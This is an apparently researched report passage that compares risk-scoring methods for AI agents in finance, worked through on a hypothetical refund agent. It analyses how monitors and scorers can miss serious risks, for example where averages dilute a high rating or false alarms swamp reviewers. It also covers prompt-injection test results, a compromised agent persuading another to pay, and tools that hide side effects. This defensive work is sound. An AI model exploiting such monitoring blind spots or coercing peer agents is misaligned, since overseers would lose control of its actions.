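Liu and colleagues' illustrations support both a narrow and a broad reading of "public-facing." They give knowledge assistants a 1 for blast radius even though that type includes customer-facing assistants, which suggests the narrow reading. But they also list customer service agents that resolve tickets independently as autonomous agents, the type with the highest average.

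They acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently and get different results. They also warn that an assessment is a snapshot, which won't capture gradual changes in an agent, and that the framework may soon go out of date.

The tier also doesn't reflect partial improvements. Suppose a strict assessor has given the refund agent four 3s, and the company then requires a person to approve every refund. That might remove the 3 for action authority, but the agent would stay High because of the other three. A manager who looked only at the tier wouldn't see that the agent had become much safer. Connections to other agents can also raise the tier, because a system of several agents takes the tier of its riskiest member.

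### An average with a threshold

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* defines its Agentic Risk Score as a weighted average, so low ratings can offset high ones, which TrustX forbids. Suppose an assessor gives the refund agent a 3 for autonomy, a 2 for reversibility, and 1s for blast radius and policy mutability (how quickly the rules behind its decisions change in use). With equal weights, the score is (3 + 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.75, well below the 2.5 threshold for mandatory controls.

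The November 2026 version of the paper also rates customer-facing agents that can issue refunds on their own authority. It gives them a 3 for autonomy, a 1 or 2 for reversibility, and a 2 for each of the other two dimensions. Their score is 2.0 or 2.25, so the controls still aren't mandatory.

An agent needs several high ratings to reach the 2.5 threshold. Four ratings from 1 to 3 can combine in 81 ways, and with equal weights only 15 of them average at least 2.5. Under TrustX's rule, all 65 combinations that contain a 3 would be High.

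An average can hide high scores on individual dimensions, as one of the paper's cases shows. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund, made leveraged bets on AI infrastructure, and in July 2026 its assets fell from about $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks. People made its investment decisions, so the paper gives it 1s for autonomy and mutability, but a 3 for blast radius and a 2 or 3 for reversibility. The paper warns that a score based only on autonomy and mutability would have made the fund look safe. But with equal weights, the full score is only 1.75 or 2.0, so the fund would still have missed the threshold.

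Another problem is that the reversibility scale seems to run in both directions. A higher total is supposed to mean more risk, but the paper gives a 1 to an agent that wrongly declines payments, on the grounds that nobody can undo the harm to the customer. It gives the hedge fund a 2 or 3 because the fund had to sell at a bad price. If a 3 means "hardest to reverse", the paper's rating of 1 or 2 for refund agents should be 3 or 2, respectively. Their score would then be 2.5 or 2.25, and 2.5 reaches the threshold.

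At 2.5, a firm has to monitor whether the agent's decisions drift from what the firm approved, use compliance agents, and install a kill switch. For customer-facing agents, the paper also limits what the agent can do alone. The agent may take an action *a* without approval only if the action's size, *v*(*a*), is at most a fixed limit *κ*. A second limit, *K*, caps the total size over a rolling period.

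The refund agent already has the first limit, set at $200, but not the second, a daily cap on total refunds. That cap is probably the control it needs most, but the agent would get one whatever its score, because the paper's 90-day plan applies both limits to every customer-facing agent.

### A product with no cut-offs

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) starts from the worst that could happen if a system makes a mistake or someone misuses it. The formula is:

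System risk = criticality × autonomy × permissions × impact

| Factor | What earns a 1 | What earns a 3 | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Non-essential features | Revenue, safety, security or legal duties depend on it | 2 |
| Autonomy | Recommendations that a person reviews | Chains tools, starts other agents or adapts across sessions | 2 |
| Permissions | Narrow, read-only access to non-sensitive data | Can change production systems or impersonate users | 2 |
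| Impact | Isolation, rate limits and easy rollback contain the damage | Damage spreads quickly and is hard to reverse | 2 |

The refund agent scores 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, out of a maximum of 81. Unlike TrustX's tier, this score falls whenever any rating improves. If a daily limit on total refunds reduced the impact rating to 1, the score would halve to 8. The Alliance sees this as an advantage because companies can use the score to plan improvements. The Alliance also tells companies to keep the four ratings alongside the score, since two systems with the same score can have very different risks.

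The published version describes a five-point scale but prints one that runs from 1 to 3. It also gives the wrong score for its high-risk example, an agent that can change access policies. The agent's ratings of 3, 2, 3 and 3 multiply to 54, but the printed score is 48. No four ratings from 1 to 3 can multiply to 48, although ratings from 1 to 5 can (4 × 4 × 3 × 1, for example). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview from the month before, also gives 48, so the number may be left over from a five-point draft.

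More importantly, the Alliance describes the tiers in words and examples without saying which scores are Low, Medium or High. One Medium example, a customer support chat that issues refunds under preset rules, is very close to the refund agent. The Alliance reasons that the company could lose money or annoy a customer, but could fix the problem and wouldn't be in danger.

It would be hard to find cut-offs that fit the examples. The Alliance puts AI that recommends medical treatments or doses in High. Such a system could plausibly get a 3 for criticality, a 1 for autonomy because a clinician reviews its advice, a 2 for permissions because it reads sensitive records, and a 3 for impact. Its score would be 18, barely above the refund agent's 16. If an assessor decided that issuing refunds means changing a production system, the refund agent would get a 3 for permissions and a score of 24, so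 any cut-off that made the medical system High would make the refund agent High too.

The examples also conflict. The Alliance rates a tool that screens job applicants' CVs as Medium. It later notes that the EU's AI Act treats AI for employment decisions as high-risk, and says that its own method flags such uses as High.

The tier determines how much of the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix a company has to apply. The matrix has more than 240 controls in 18 areas. A Low system needs a core subset and may get fast-track approval. A Medium system needs most of the controls (150 in the Alliance's sample statement for regulators). A High system needs all the relevant controls and an independent audit at least once a year.

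### Ratings without a total

A company could also keep the ratings separate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) assigns each deployment to one of five autonomy tiers, from T0 to T4, based on evidence. It records six other properties alongside the tier, including how sensitive the data is, whether the agent's actions are reversible, and who is accountable for the system. A reader can see that an agent is autonomous and that its actions are hard to undo, without having to accept a set weighting of one against the other.

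This design also gives a separate status, U, to agents whose limits or fallback arrangements nobody has specified. The company then has to fix the gap, suspend the agent's work or formally accept a high risk. This is stricter than TrustX, which averages over the dimensions that apply to a type of agent and has no published rule for unknown answers. A profile's disadvantage is that it doesn't rank agents.

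### Trials on real agents

There is little evidence yet that any of the three scoring methods works on real agents. Liu and colleagues' seven profiles are hypothetical. The Responsible AI Institute, the organisation behind TrustX, aims to provide such evidence through its programme *TrustX for Finance* (2026). U.S. Bank and NatWest are contributing real uses of agents, and the institute plans to test agents in a controlled environment, including under attack. Its announcement of the programme includes no results.

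Even so, Saxena's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* gives a practical reason to use TrustX, which Saxena helped create. It describes payment agents that began by making recommendations to staff. Companies then relaxed the approval rules and connected new tools, one reasonable step at a time, until a high-risk system was running under the controls for a cautious pilot. TrustX requires companies to reassess an agent after such changes, and it produces a report they can show to a regulator. Both would help with this problem even if the tiers were only roughly right. But the account comes from conversations with banks and payment networks, and includes no figures.

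The Alliance's scored examples are hypothetical too. The finance paper rates real events, but only after they happened. In one, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The chatbot scores between 1.25 and 1.75 with equal weights, too low for the paper's threshold to require any controls. That might be the right result for such a small loss, although the same wrong answer could have misled any customer who asked. One case can't show whether agents with higher scores cause more harm, and the paper calls the score "a triage instrument, not a validated risk metric".

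## Can a score be computed from an inventory of the agent's tools and connections?

An assessor filling in the TrustX questionnaire has to decide whether the refund agent has full transaction execution authority, and could reasonably answer either way. An inventory would record plainer facts, for example that the agent can issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. If the inventory is machine-readable, a program can calculate a score from it, and the same inventory will always give the same score.

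The idea comes from the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. A company can search these lists to find which of its products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. But for an agent, such a list leaves out the most important facts. It might show that the refund agent uses a payments library, but not that the agent can pay customers without anyone's approval.

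Several projects are therefore extending the list to agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives a sample entry for a file-management server, including its version and its permissions to read one folder and write to another. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM*, a working draft, covers an agent's models, tools, memory, knowledge sources and the other agents it has discovered. It calls for updating the inventory whenever one of these changes. Neither document includes a risk score.

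### The record behind AgentRiskBOM's score

*AgentRiskBOM*, from June 2026, does include one. Its record's ten groups of fields cover the agent's identity, model, prompts, tools, memory and data, orchestration (how software runs the agent's steps), autonomy, links to other agents, logs, and the origin of the record. The refund agent's known properties would fit into these fields. The company would also have to state whether the agent has an emergency stop, who can change its prompt, and whether its login has more access than the job needs.

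Those answers help determine governance weakness, one of the score's six inputs, which also rises if nobody has to approve the use of risky tools. The tool input depends only on the riskiest tool, so an agent with one dangerous tool gets the same value as an agent with five.

The paper grades autonomy and tools on numbered levels, but it doesn't define the levels and it omits the weights and the formula, so readers can't calculate the refund agent's score from the paper alone.

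### Could the schema have missed a risk?

The researchers wrote records for 13 open-source agents, including the coding assistant Aider and the general-purpose agent AutoGPT, and 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as memory leakage and missing approval. For each category that applied to an agent, they checked whether an inventory had the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. Their own schema (the fixed set of fields) had these fields for all of the applicable categories. An inventory in the style of a software bill of materials had them for 10.5 per cent, and one that also described models and datasets had them for 20.9 per cent.

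The schema was very likely to do this well because the same researchers chose the categories, decided which fields each one needs, and designed the fields. For example, noticing an unsafe external action requires fields for side effects and approval gates, and the schema has both. If it had lacked one, the researchers could have added it before the test. The paper calls the scenarios a "coverage instrument" and doesn't claim that they show whether an attack would succeed.

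The low figures for the older inventories are more informative, but unsurprising, because lists of software packages were not designed to record who approves payments. A harder test would use someone else's list of risks, or give reviewers the records of agents with known problems and count how many of those problems they find.

Another of the paper's tests was similarly easy to pass. The researchers made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval gate or switching off logging, and a program that compares versions found all 33, as any working comparison of two structured records should. The program is still useful, because a busy reviewer can overlook a one-line change to an agent's permissions. But if an engineer gives the agent a new tool and doesn't update the record, the program can't detect the change.

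The records show that many of these agents keep too little evidence for anyone to reconstruct an incident. The coding agents scored highest for auditability, but they averaged only 34.6 out of 100. Agents that answer questions from retrieved documents averaged 21.0.

### Seven high-risk agents and one High score

The 13 agents had a mean risk score of 53.5 out of 100. AutoGPT scored highest, at 71.0, and was the only one in the High band. None was Critical, and the other twelve were in the two bands between Low and High. Yet seven agents had an autonomy level of at least 3 and at least one tool in tier 4 or higher, which puts them in what the paper calls the high-risk quadrant.

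The quadrant uses two inputs and the score combines six, so modest values for data, exposure or memory can presumably offset high values for autonomy and tools. Suppose all six inputs ran from 0 to 100 and had equal weight. An agent with 80 for both autonomy and tools and 40 for the other four inputs would score 53, about the average for the 13 agents, even though it could take drastic actions without supervision. The mismatch between the quadrant and the score also depends on where the High band starts, which the paper doesn't specify.

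The bands look like the weakest part of the method. When the researchers rescored the agents with a second, penalty-based formula, the two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73 (identical rankings would give 1). But only 6 of the 13 band labels matched, and the researchers accept that the thresholds need calibration. Both formulas use the same records, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that agents with higher scores cause more harm.

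A security team deciding which agents to review first may do better with the quadrant, because an agent that can take serious actions on its own stays in the quadrant no matter how little it remembers.

### Scoring the refund agent from its list of tools

*Recursive Governance*, a July 2026 proposal for financial institutions, prints its whole formula:

R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T

I is the agent's impact, from 1 to 10, and A is its autonomy, from 1 to 5. T is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools, with a maximum of 20.

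| Type of tool | Weight | The refund agent's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Customer messages, order records |
| Reads external data | 1 | None |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 | None |
| Makes irreversible changes | 5 | Refunds, email |

The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 (75 per cent of the maximum) are in Tier 1, the riskiest, and those that score at least 15.2 (40 per cent) are in Tier 2. The paper's trade-execution agent has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13. Its score is 30 + 5.2 = 35.2, which puts it in Tier 1.

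The refund agent's autonomy is a 4, the level for agents that escalate exceptions while nobody reviews their routine actions. Its impact is harder to rate because the scale describes only three points: 1 for agents that only retrieve information, 5 for agents that advise a human decision-maker, and 10 for agents that can write directly to a trading or credit system without confirmation. A 6 seems reasonable for an agent that acts on its own but with small amounts of money. The tools add up to 11, so the score is 0.6 × 6 × 4 + 0.4 × 11 = 18.8, or Tier 2.

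| Change to the refund agent's ratings | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 2 |
| Refunds count as reversible | 17.8 | 2 |
| One combined tool for refunds and email | 16.8 | 2 |
| Impact of 4 instead of 6 | 14.0 | 3 |
| Impact of 10 instead of 6 | 28.4 | 2 |

The inventory supplies the smaller part of this score, since impact and autonomy contribute 14.4 of the 18.8 points. A scanner can't determine the impact rating, which the head of the business line assigns and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns. At this level of autonomy, one more point of impact adds 2.4 to the score, more than the 2 points added by another irreversible tool. If a manager raised the refund limit to $2,000, the list of tools would stay the same, so the score wouldn't change unless somebody also raised the impact rating.

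The constants are judgements too. The paper describes the cap of 20 as a value chosen for its simulation, which a real institution would have to calibrate against operational data.

The cap is meant to stop a long list of harmless tools from inflating the score, and the agent with 60 read-only tools does stay in Tier 3, with a score of 9.2. But the refund agent is a counterexample to the paper's claimed proof that the breadth of an agent's tools alone can never raise its tier. Without any tools it would score 14.4, which is Tier 3. Four read-only internal tools would add 0.8 and bring it to 15.2, which is Tier 2. The paper does prove that tools can contribute at most 8 points, too few to reach Tier 2 without points from impact and autonomy.

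Adding up the weights also ignores what tools can do in combination. An agent that can read a private customer list and send email gets a tool score of 5.5, while one that can read public market prices and send email gets 6, although it has no private data to leak. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* gives higher ratings to skills that enable such combinations, for example by reading data that another skill could send out, but doing so requires judging each skill.

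### How a failure spreads between agents

*Recursive Governance* also treats the inventory as a graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the second depends on the first, either by using its output or by calling it as a tool. When an agent fails a behavioural test, the framework blocks every agent downstream of it. It also calculates a composite score for each agent, adding 15 points for every failed agent upstream and 5 for every blocked one.

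Suppose the company connects the refund agent to a sorting agent, which labels incoming messages, and a reporting agent, which summarises the refunds for managers. The refund agent relies on the sorting agent's labels, but the sorting agent then fails its test.

| Agent | Own score | Added points | Composite score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 7.4 | 0 | 7.4 | Failed |
| Refund | 18.8 | 15 | 33.8 | Blocked |
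| Reporting | 4.8 | 15 + 5 | 24.8 | Blocked |

The refund agent's composite score is above 28.5, but the agent stays in Tier 2 because tiers depend only on an agent's own score. The composite score also doesn't determine which agents the framework blocks. If it did, a trading agent with a score of 35.2 might never be allowed to run, even when everything upstream of it worked.

The paper tests this in a simulation with 17 invented agents and 15 arrows. When the researchers forced the trade-execution agent to fail, the framework blocked the six agents downstream of it and left the other ten running, as the paper proves it must under its rule. The simulation therefore shows that the code follows the rule, but not how often a failure in one real agent harms the agents that depend on it.

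The rule is also all-or-nothing. One of the six blocked agents formats reports using input from two others, only one of which was blocked. A company might prefer an incomplete report to none.

The direction of the arrows also matters. If a scheduling agent calls a payments agent as a tool, the arrow runs from payments to scheduling, so a failure in the payments agent blocks the scheduler. A compromised scheduler is at least as worrying. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents tend to assume that requests from upstream agents are authorized, so the scheduler might persuade a healthy payments agent to pay. The rule would leave the payments agent running unless the inventory also listed the scheduler's request as an output that the payments agent uses. Listing it would create a loop, and the framework handles loops by treating each round as a separate copy of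 the agent, up to a fixed number of rounds.

An attacker may take a route that a list of declared dependencies wouldn't include, as the attacker does in the Australian Signals Directorate's scheduling scenario.

### When the record doesn't match the agent

*AgentRiskBOM* depends on accurate declarations, as the paper acknowledges. AgentBOM's *Offline AI agent bill of materials and attack surface scanner* instead builds the record from the agent's source code and prints a result such as "high (70/100)". But scanners can disagree about what an agent contains. In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran their own tool and three others on the same 100 projects.

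| Scanner | Agents found | Tools and other capabilities found | Links between agents and capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 784 | 565 | 403 |
| Drako | 141 | 194 | 0 |
| Cisco | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Trusera | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two companies could apply the same formula to the same code and get very different scores because they used different scanners. A higher count isn't necessarily more accurate, and some scanners mainly look for models and software packages. If the inventory doesn't link agents to their tools, a program also can't tell which agent has the dangerous tool.

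AgentFlow covers only Python programs built with five common frameworks. Wang and colleagues also used it to look for agents in which untrusted text could reach a powerful tool. They inspected 100 agents that had such tools but that AgentFlow hadn't flagged, and found 9 risks. AgentFlow missed them mainly because of custom code around the tools and tools that the program attaches only while it runs.

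Even a complete list of tools can be wrong about what they do. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to agents. They used a language model to compare each tool's description with its code. This method was right on about 97 per cent of 400 real examples that people had also checked by hand.

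The description did not match the code for 9.9 per cent of the tools, and 35 per cent of the servers had at least one such tool. Another 11.3 per cent of the tools had no description. In about a quarter of the mismatches, the description left out side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. According to its description, one tool required a user to approve each order to a trading exchange, but its code submitted orders directly. Another tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service.

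The most important entry in the refund agent's record could be wrong in a similar way. If the refund tool's description stated a $200 limit that the code didn't enforce, an inventory built from descriptions would still list that limit. The company might then rate the impact at 6 even though the agent could pay out any amount.

One remedy is to record what the agent does as well as what it should do. CycloneDX is a widely used standard for bills of materials. According to OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, the next version, planned for fall 2026, will put an agent's declared behaviour, including its permitted tools and required approvals, alongside its observed behaviour. The agent can write the record of its own work, for a test suite or an independent assessor to verify. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a graph that links tool calls, changes to memory and messages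 between agents, so that an auditor could trace a wrongful payment back to the text that caused it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents that adapt to one another over several rounds can behave in ways that none of them does alone, so accurate records of each agent could still miss the problem. Agents that run on the same model can also share its blind spots. A company could find these agents with an inventory that lists each agent's model, but in *Recursive Governance* a shared model doesn't create an arrow, so a failure in one agent wouldn't affect the other's composite score.

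## Can each action be scored while the agent is running?

Even with an accurate inventory, the refund agent has a single score for everything it does, so the $15 refund for a lost parcel gets the same score as the $195 refund for one that arrived safely. Some designers therefore score each action just before the agent carries it out, based on the details of the case, and use the score to decide whether the action goes ahead.

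Sometimes a simple rule is enough. If the company never refunds delivered orders, a program can check the order record and block the payment without a score. But customers may have good reasons to want a refund for a delivered order, such as a broken product, and nobody can write a rule in advance for every case. A score can take several facts into account at once.

### How AURA scores an action

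*AURA*, which two researchers at the University of Exeter published in October 2025, scores actions this way. Developers can build it into an agent as a Python package or use a web page to assess the agent before launch.

A language model reads the proposed action and picks out its contexts, which are facts about the situation that affect the risk. It also proposes dimensions, which are the kinds of risk to consider. Some dimensions apply to every agent and come from eleven governance frameworks, including NIST's. All eleven cover accountability, and ten cover fairness. Other dimensions depend on the industry or the action. The model then rates the action from 0 to 1 on each dimension, separately for each context relevant to that dimension.

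Each dimension has a weight *u*. Each context has a weight *p* within its dimension, and these add up to 1. If *s* is a rating, the score is:

γ = sum over dimensions of *u* × (sum over contexts of *p* × *s*)

Normalised γ = 100 × γ ÷ (sum of all *u*)

Normalised gamma is therefore a weighted average of the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the company gives fraud twice the weight of three other dimensions. For the $195 refund, the model rates fraud at 1.0 in the context of the order record, because the record contradicts the customer, and at 0.6 in the context of the customer's message. If the order record has three-quarters of the weight, the fraud rating is 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9.

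| Dimension | Weight | $15 refund | $195 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Financial loss | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Normalised gamma | | 18 | 62 |

Under the paper's sample thresholds, actions that score below 30 are approved automatically, those from 30 to 60 need safeguards, and those above 60 go to a person. The $15 refund would go through and a person would review the $195 one, which is what the company would want. But this result depends on the weights. If all four dimensions counted equally, the $195 refund would score 55, and a person might never review it.

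Rating every action from scratch would be slow and expensive, so *AURA* stores past actions and their scores. If a new action exactly matches a stored one, *AURA* reuses the old score. If the two are only similar, it recalculates the parts where the context differs. Staff can inspect, edit and delete the stored entries. But a mistake in a stored score affects every later match. If the model once underrated the risk of a common type of refund request, the agent could keep approving such requests until someone noticed.

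The researchers acknowledge that language models can respond differently to requests that mean the same thing, and conclude that in most contexts the models can't evaluate risk reliably on their own. The model can also make up risk dimensions while the agent runs, so two assessments of the same refund might not cover the same risks. The program therefore asks a person for help when ratings conflict or the memory contains few similar cases. This works if the model's mistakes come with signs of uncertainty, but the program might not ask if the model confidently gives a dangerous action a low rating.

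### The sign-up example

The paper's case study is an agent that creates accounts on websites. The agent is about to submit personal data to an untrusted site, and nobody has verified the user. The program rates five dimensions, and the highest ratings are 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility. The agent pauses, asks the user which email address to use, and checks the user's identity before it submits the form.

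The paper gives the normalised gamma score as 0.58, although it defines the scale as 0 to 100. The intended score is probably 58, because the paper places it in the band that calls for a warning, and one of its tables also gives the thresholds as 0.30 and 0.60. A score of 0.58 out of 100 would be one of the lowest possible, and the agent would submit the form without asking. Software that made the same mistake, calculating scores from 0 to 1 but comparing them with thresholds of 30 and 60, would approve every action, however risky.

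The paper is also inconsistent about what happens to an action at the upper threshold. The action goes to a person under the sample thresholds but is blocked under the default safeguards. Readers can't recalculate the score because the example leaves out the weights and two of the five ratings.

According to the paper, the method reduces unintended registrations and data leaks, but the paper reports no counts of either. It also doesn't measure how often the scores agree with human judgement or predict harm. The case study explains how the method is supposed to work, but there is no evidence yet that it is accurate.

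### How an average can hide a serious risk

Because gamma is an average, low ratings can offset a high one. Suppose the model rates an action on ten equally weighted dimensions, giving one a 1.0 and the other nine 0.1. Gamma is 100 × (1.0 + 9 × 0.1) ÷ 10 = 19. Under the sample thresholds, this action would get automatic approval even though it has the worst possible rating on one dimension.

This pattern could be common, because many of the dimensions that apply to every agent have little to do with any particular action. A refund can be clearly fraudulent without raising any problem of fairness or privacy. The paper also suggests giving 50 per cent of the weight to the universal dimensions, 40 per cent to those for the industry and only 10 per cent to those specific to the action. With that split, even if the model rated every action-specific risk 1.0, those risks would add only 10 points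 to the score, which isn't enough on its own to lift the action out of the lowest band.

*AURA* includes a second measure, the concentration coefficient, that can reveal the problem. It is 200 times the square root of the variance, which is the weighted average of the squared differences between each rating and the mean. Here the variance is (0.81² + 9 × 0.09²) ÷ 10 = 0.0729, so the coefficient is 54 on a scale from 0 to 100. It would be 0 if all ten ratings were equal.

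For actions with a low gamma and a high variance, the paper recommends reviewing the outliers. But the sample thresholds use only gamma, so the agent would act before anyone reviewed them. A developer would have to add the coefficient to the decision rule and choose a cut-off, because the paper doesn't provide one. The sign-up example has a gamma three times as high as the ten-dimension example, but its variance of 0.07 gives it almost the same coefficient, about 53.

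The coefficient also becomes less useful as the number of dimensions grows. In the table, one dimension has a rating of 1.0 and the rest have 0.1.

| Dimensions | Gamma | Concentration coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.5 | 78 |
| 5 | 28 | 72 |
| 10 | 19 | 54 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 39 |

The serious risk is just enough to trigger safeguards when there are four dimensions, but with five the agent acts without them. A developer who added dimensions to be thorough would make the system more permissive, which is the opposite of what happens in TrustX.

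A rule based on the highest rating, such as sending any action rated 0.9 on any dimension to a person, would catch the serious risk however many dimensions there were. One of the paper's default safeguards can similarly escalate an action with a medium legal risk, whatever its overall score. But with enough dimensions, such rules could send a large share of harmless actions to people.

### A risk budget for the whole task

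Scoring actions separately can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by giving each task a budget of 20 points, and every step uses up a little of it.

Part of a step's score comes from fixed rules. A low-risk step starts at 0.5 points, a medium one at 2, a high one at 6 and a critical one at 12. The rules multiply this by a factor for the type of operation, from 0.8 for reading data to 2.2 for anything irreversible. They also raise the score if the step involves an outside party or personal data. The program then combines the result with a risk rating from a language model, which also considers what has happened in the task so far.

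If a refund counts as high-risk and irreversible, the rules give it a score of at least 6 × 2.2 = 13.2. A second refund in the same task would bring the total to at least 26.4, which is over the budget. The rules give a $15 refund and a $195 refund the same score because they don't use the amount or the order record. Only the language model's rating could distinguish the two. The budget also applies to each task separately, so it wouldn't limit total refunds across all customers as a daily cap would.

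The rules are much stricter about email. A message to a customer would count as critical because it goes to an outside address, so it would use at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 38.9 points, nearly twice the budget. Unless the language model's rating lowered that number, the refund agent couldn't write to any customer.

The program also tries to account for rare disasters. It generates 200 possible outputs for a step and looks at the 5 per cent with the highest risk scores. If two of the 200 score 100 points and the rest score zero, the average is only 1 point, but the top 5 per cent average 20. The program gives extra weight to the worst of these. If the result exceeds the remaining risk budget, it makes the agent try something else, and after several failed attempts it ends the task. This takes 2.34 times as much computation as running the agent without a defence.

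In one set of prompt injection tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 40.35 per cent of the time with this method, 71.75 per cent when the researchers replaced its focus on the worst outcomes with an ordinary average, and 55.5 per cent with no defence at all. The comparison isn't very convincing evidence against averages, because it is hard to see why a weakened defence should do worse than none.

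### What the measured error rates mean

Pan and colleagues also report error rates for their method and five others. They ran all six with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing attacks on agents and defences against them. A false positive is a harmless case that a method flags as risky, and a false negative is a risky case that it misses.

| Method | False positives | False negatives |
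|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' method | 36.68% | 3.93% |
| Sentinel | 89.81% | 4.96% |
| GuardAgent | 65.07% | 5.04% |
| Firewalls | 47.21% | 12.74% |
| DRIFT | 69.40% | 15.81% |
| Progent | 37.28% | 46.51% |
| No defence | 43.26% | 47.51% |

Their method has the lowest rate of both errors, but the labels don't quite match what was measured. In every row, the false positive rate is 100 per cent minus the share of tasks the agent completed, so a task the agent failed through incompetence counts as a false alarm. That is why the agent in the last row, which has no defence and flags nothing, still has a false positive rate above zero. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that succeeded.

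These rates also apply to whole tasks, not single actions, so the rate of false alarms per action could be much lower than 36.68 per cent. The results for GPT-5.2, a later model, suggest it may be. The same calculation gives 23.57 per cent false positives with the researchers' method and 23.09 per cent with no defence, so very few tasks seem to have failed because of the method. The method reduced the rate of successful attacks from 6.78 to 1.36 per cent.

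Mistakes by the scorer can reduce useful work even when they hardly affect security. When the researchers corrupted 10 per cent of the risk ratings in another test, the share of attacks that succeeded rose only from 45.15 to 45.61 per cent, but the agents' success rate on tasks without an attack fell from 63.63 to 59.37 per cent.

### If one action in 1,000 is risky

False alarms matter most when risky actions are rare. Suppose a scorer wrongly flagged 36.68 per cent of harmless single actions and missed 3.93 per cent of risky ones, and the refund agent took 100,000 actions, of which 100 were risky. The scorer would catch 96 of the risky actions but would also flag 36,643 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 0.3 per cent of its 36,739 flags would be correct.

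| False positive rate | Harmless actions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 36.68% | 36,643 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |

Even a scorer that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless actions would raise about ten false alarms for every correct flag. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 0.1 per cent of harmless actions. A test with a high share of attacks can make a scorer look better than it would in ordinary work. For example, if one action in ten were risky, about 23 per cent of the original scorer's flags would be correct.

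How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. If the agent only has to check the order record again, the company can tolerate thousands of false alarms. If a person spends two minutes on each flag, 36,739 flags would take more than 1,200 hours. Reviewers would also probably stop reading carefully if they found only one real problem in nearly 400 cases. The company could raise the threshold to get fewer flags, but it would then miss more risky actions.

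### Microsoft's score for running agents

Microsoft uses continuous scoring in its security products, but it scores the agent rather than each action. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) announced features in October 2026 that Microsoft says help organisations contain agent risk and adapt their protection continuously. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that one feature, Dynamic Agent Risk, gives each agent a score and keeps updating it with signals from Microsoft's identity, device, cloud and network tools. The score rises when an agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended.

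As the score rises, the system restricts the agent in stages. The agent might first lose write access but still be able to read data. The system can also hold higher-impact actions until a person approves them, and at the highest scores it isolates or stops the agent. This is more flexible than an earlier preview, for which Microsoft listed blocking as the only control.

For the refund agent, the first few wrongful payments might not raise the score, because paying refunds is its normal behaviour. If the score did rise and the agent lost its ability to make changes, even the customer with the lost parcel would have to wait for the $15. Removing that ability may still be the right response if an attacker has taken over the agent, since any of its next actions could be harmful.

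The public descriptions leave out much of what a customer would need to check the score. Riley gives no formula, weights or error rates. Microsoft has given slightly more detail about a similar score for data security. On an event page posted by Emily Perina (2026), a Microsoft employee wrote in May that the software compares an agent's responses, data access and sharing with the company's policies and with normal behaviour, then combines these signals into a score and a risk level. A user replied to ask whether any documentation explained this.

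Staff can see a report from Microsoft on an individual agent, with its risk level and the suspicious events from up to the past 90 days. This helps an investigator, but without the weights, nobody outside Microsoft can work out how much each event contributed or repeat the calculation.

The score also needs a policy that acts on it. Microsoft warns that if a company hasn't set up an access policy for its agents, the system allows all their access requests by default. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* recommends a standard policy and says it will block only agents that behave abnormally and leave legitimate ones unaffected. But a legitimate agent can behave abnormally for good reasons. For example, the refund agent might issue five times as many refunds as usual in the week after Christmas.

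False alarms could affect many companies. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its system for managing them. If the score wrongly restricted one in 1,000 of those agents, 50,000 would lose some of their powers, some perhaps before a person had looked at the case. Riley explains that a change in an agent's score prompts Microsoft's "Guardian Agents" to investigate, and that they can contain the agent on their own, under policies and approval rules that people control.

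## Can test results replace expert judgement?

Microsoft's score responds to what an agent does after launch. Before launch, a company can also test an agent in hundreds of trial conversations and count how often it does something wrong. This replaces an assessor's guess about the agent's behaviour with an observation. But people still have to choose what to test, what counts as wrong and how much each kind of failure matters, and those choices can greatly change the result.

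### From a category to a failure rate

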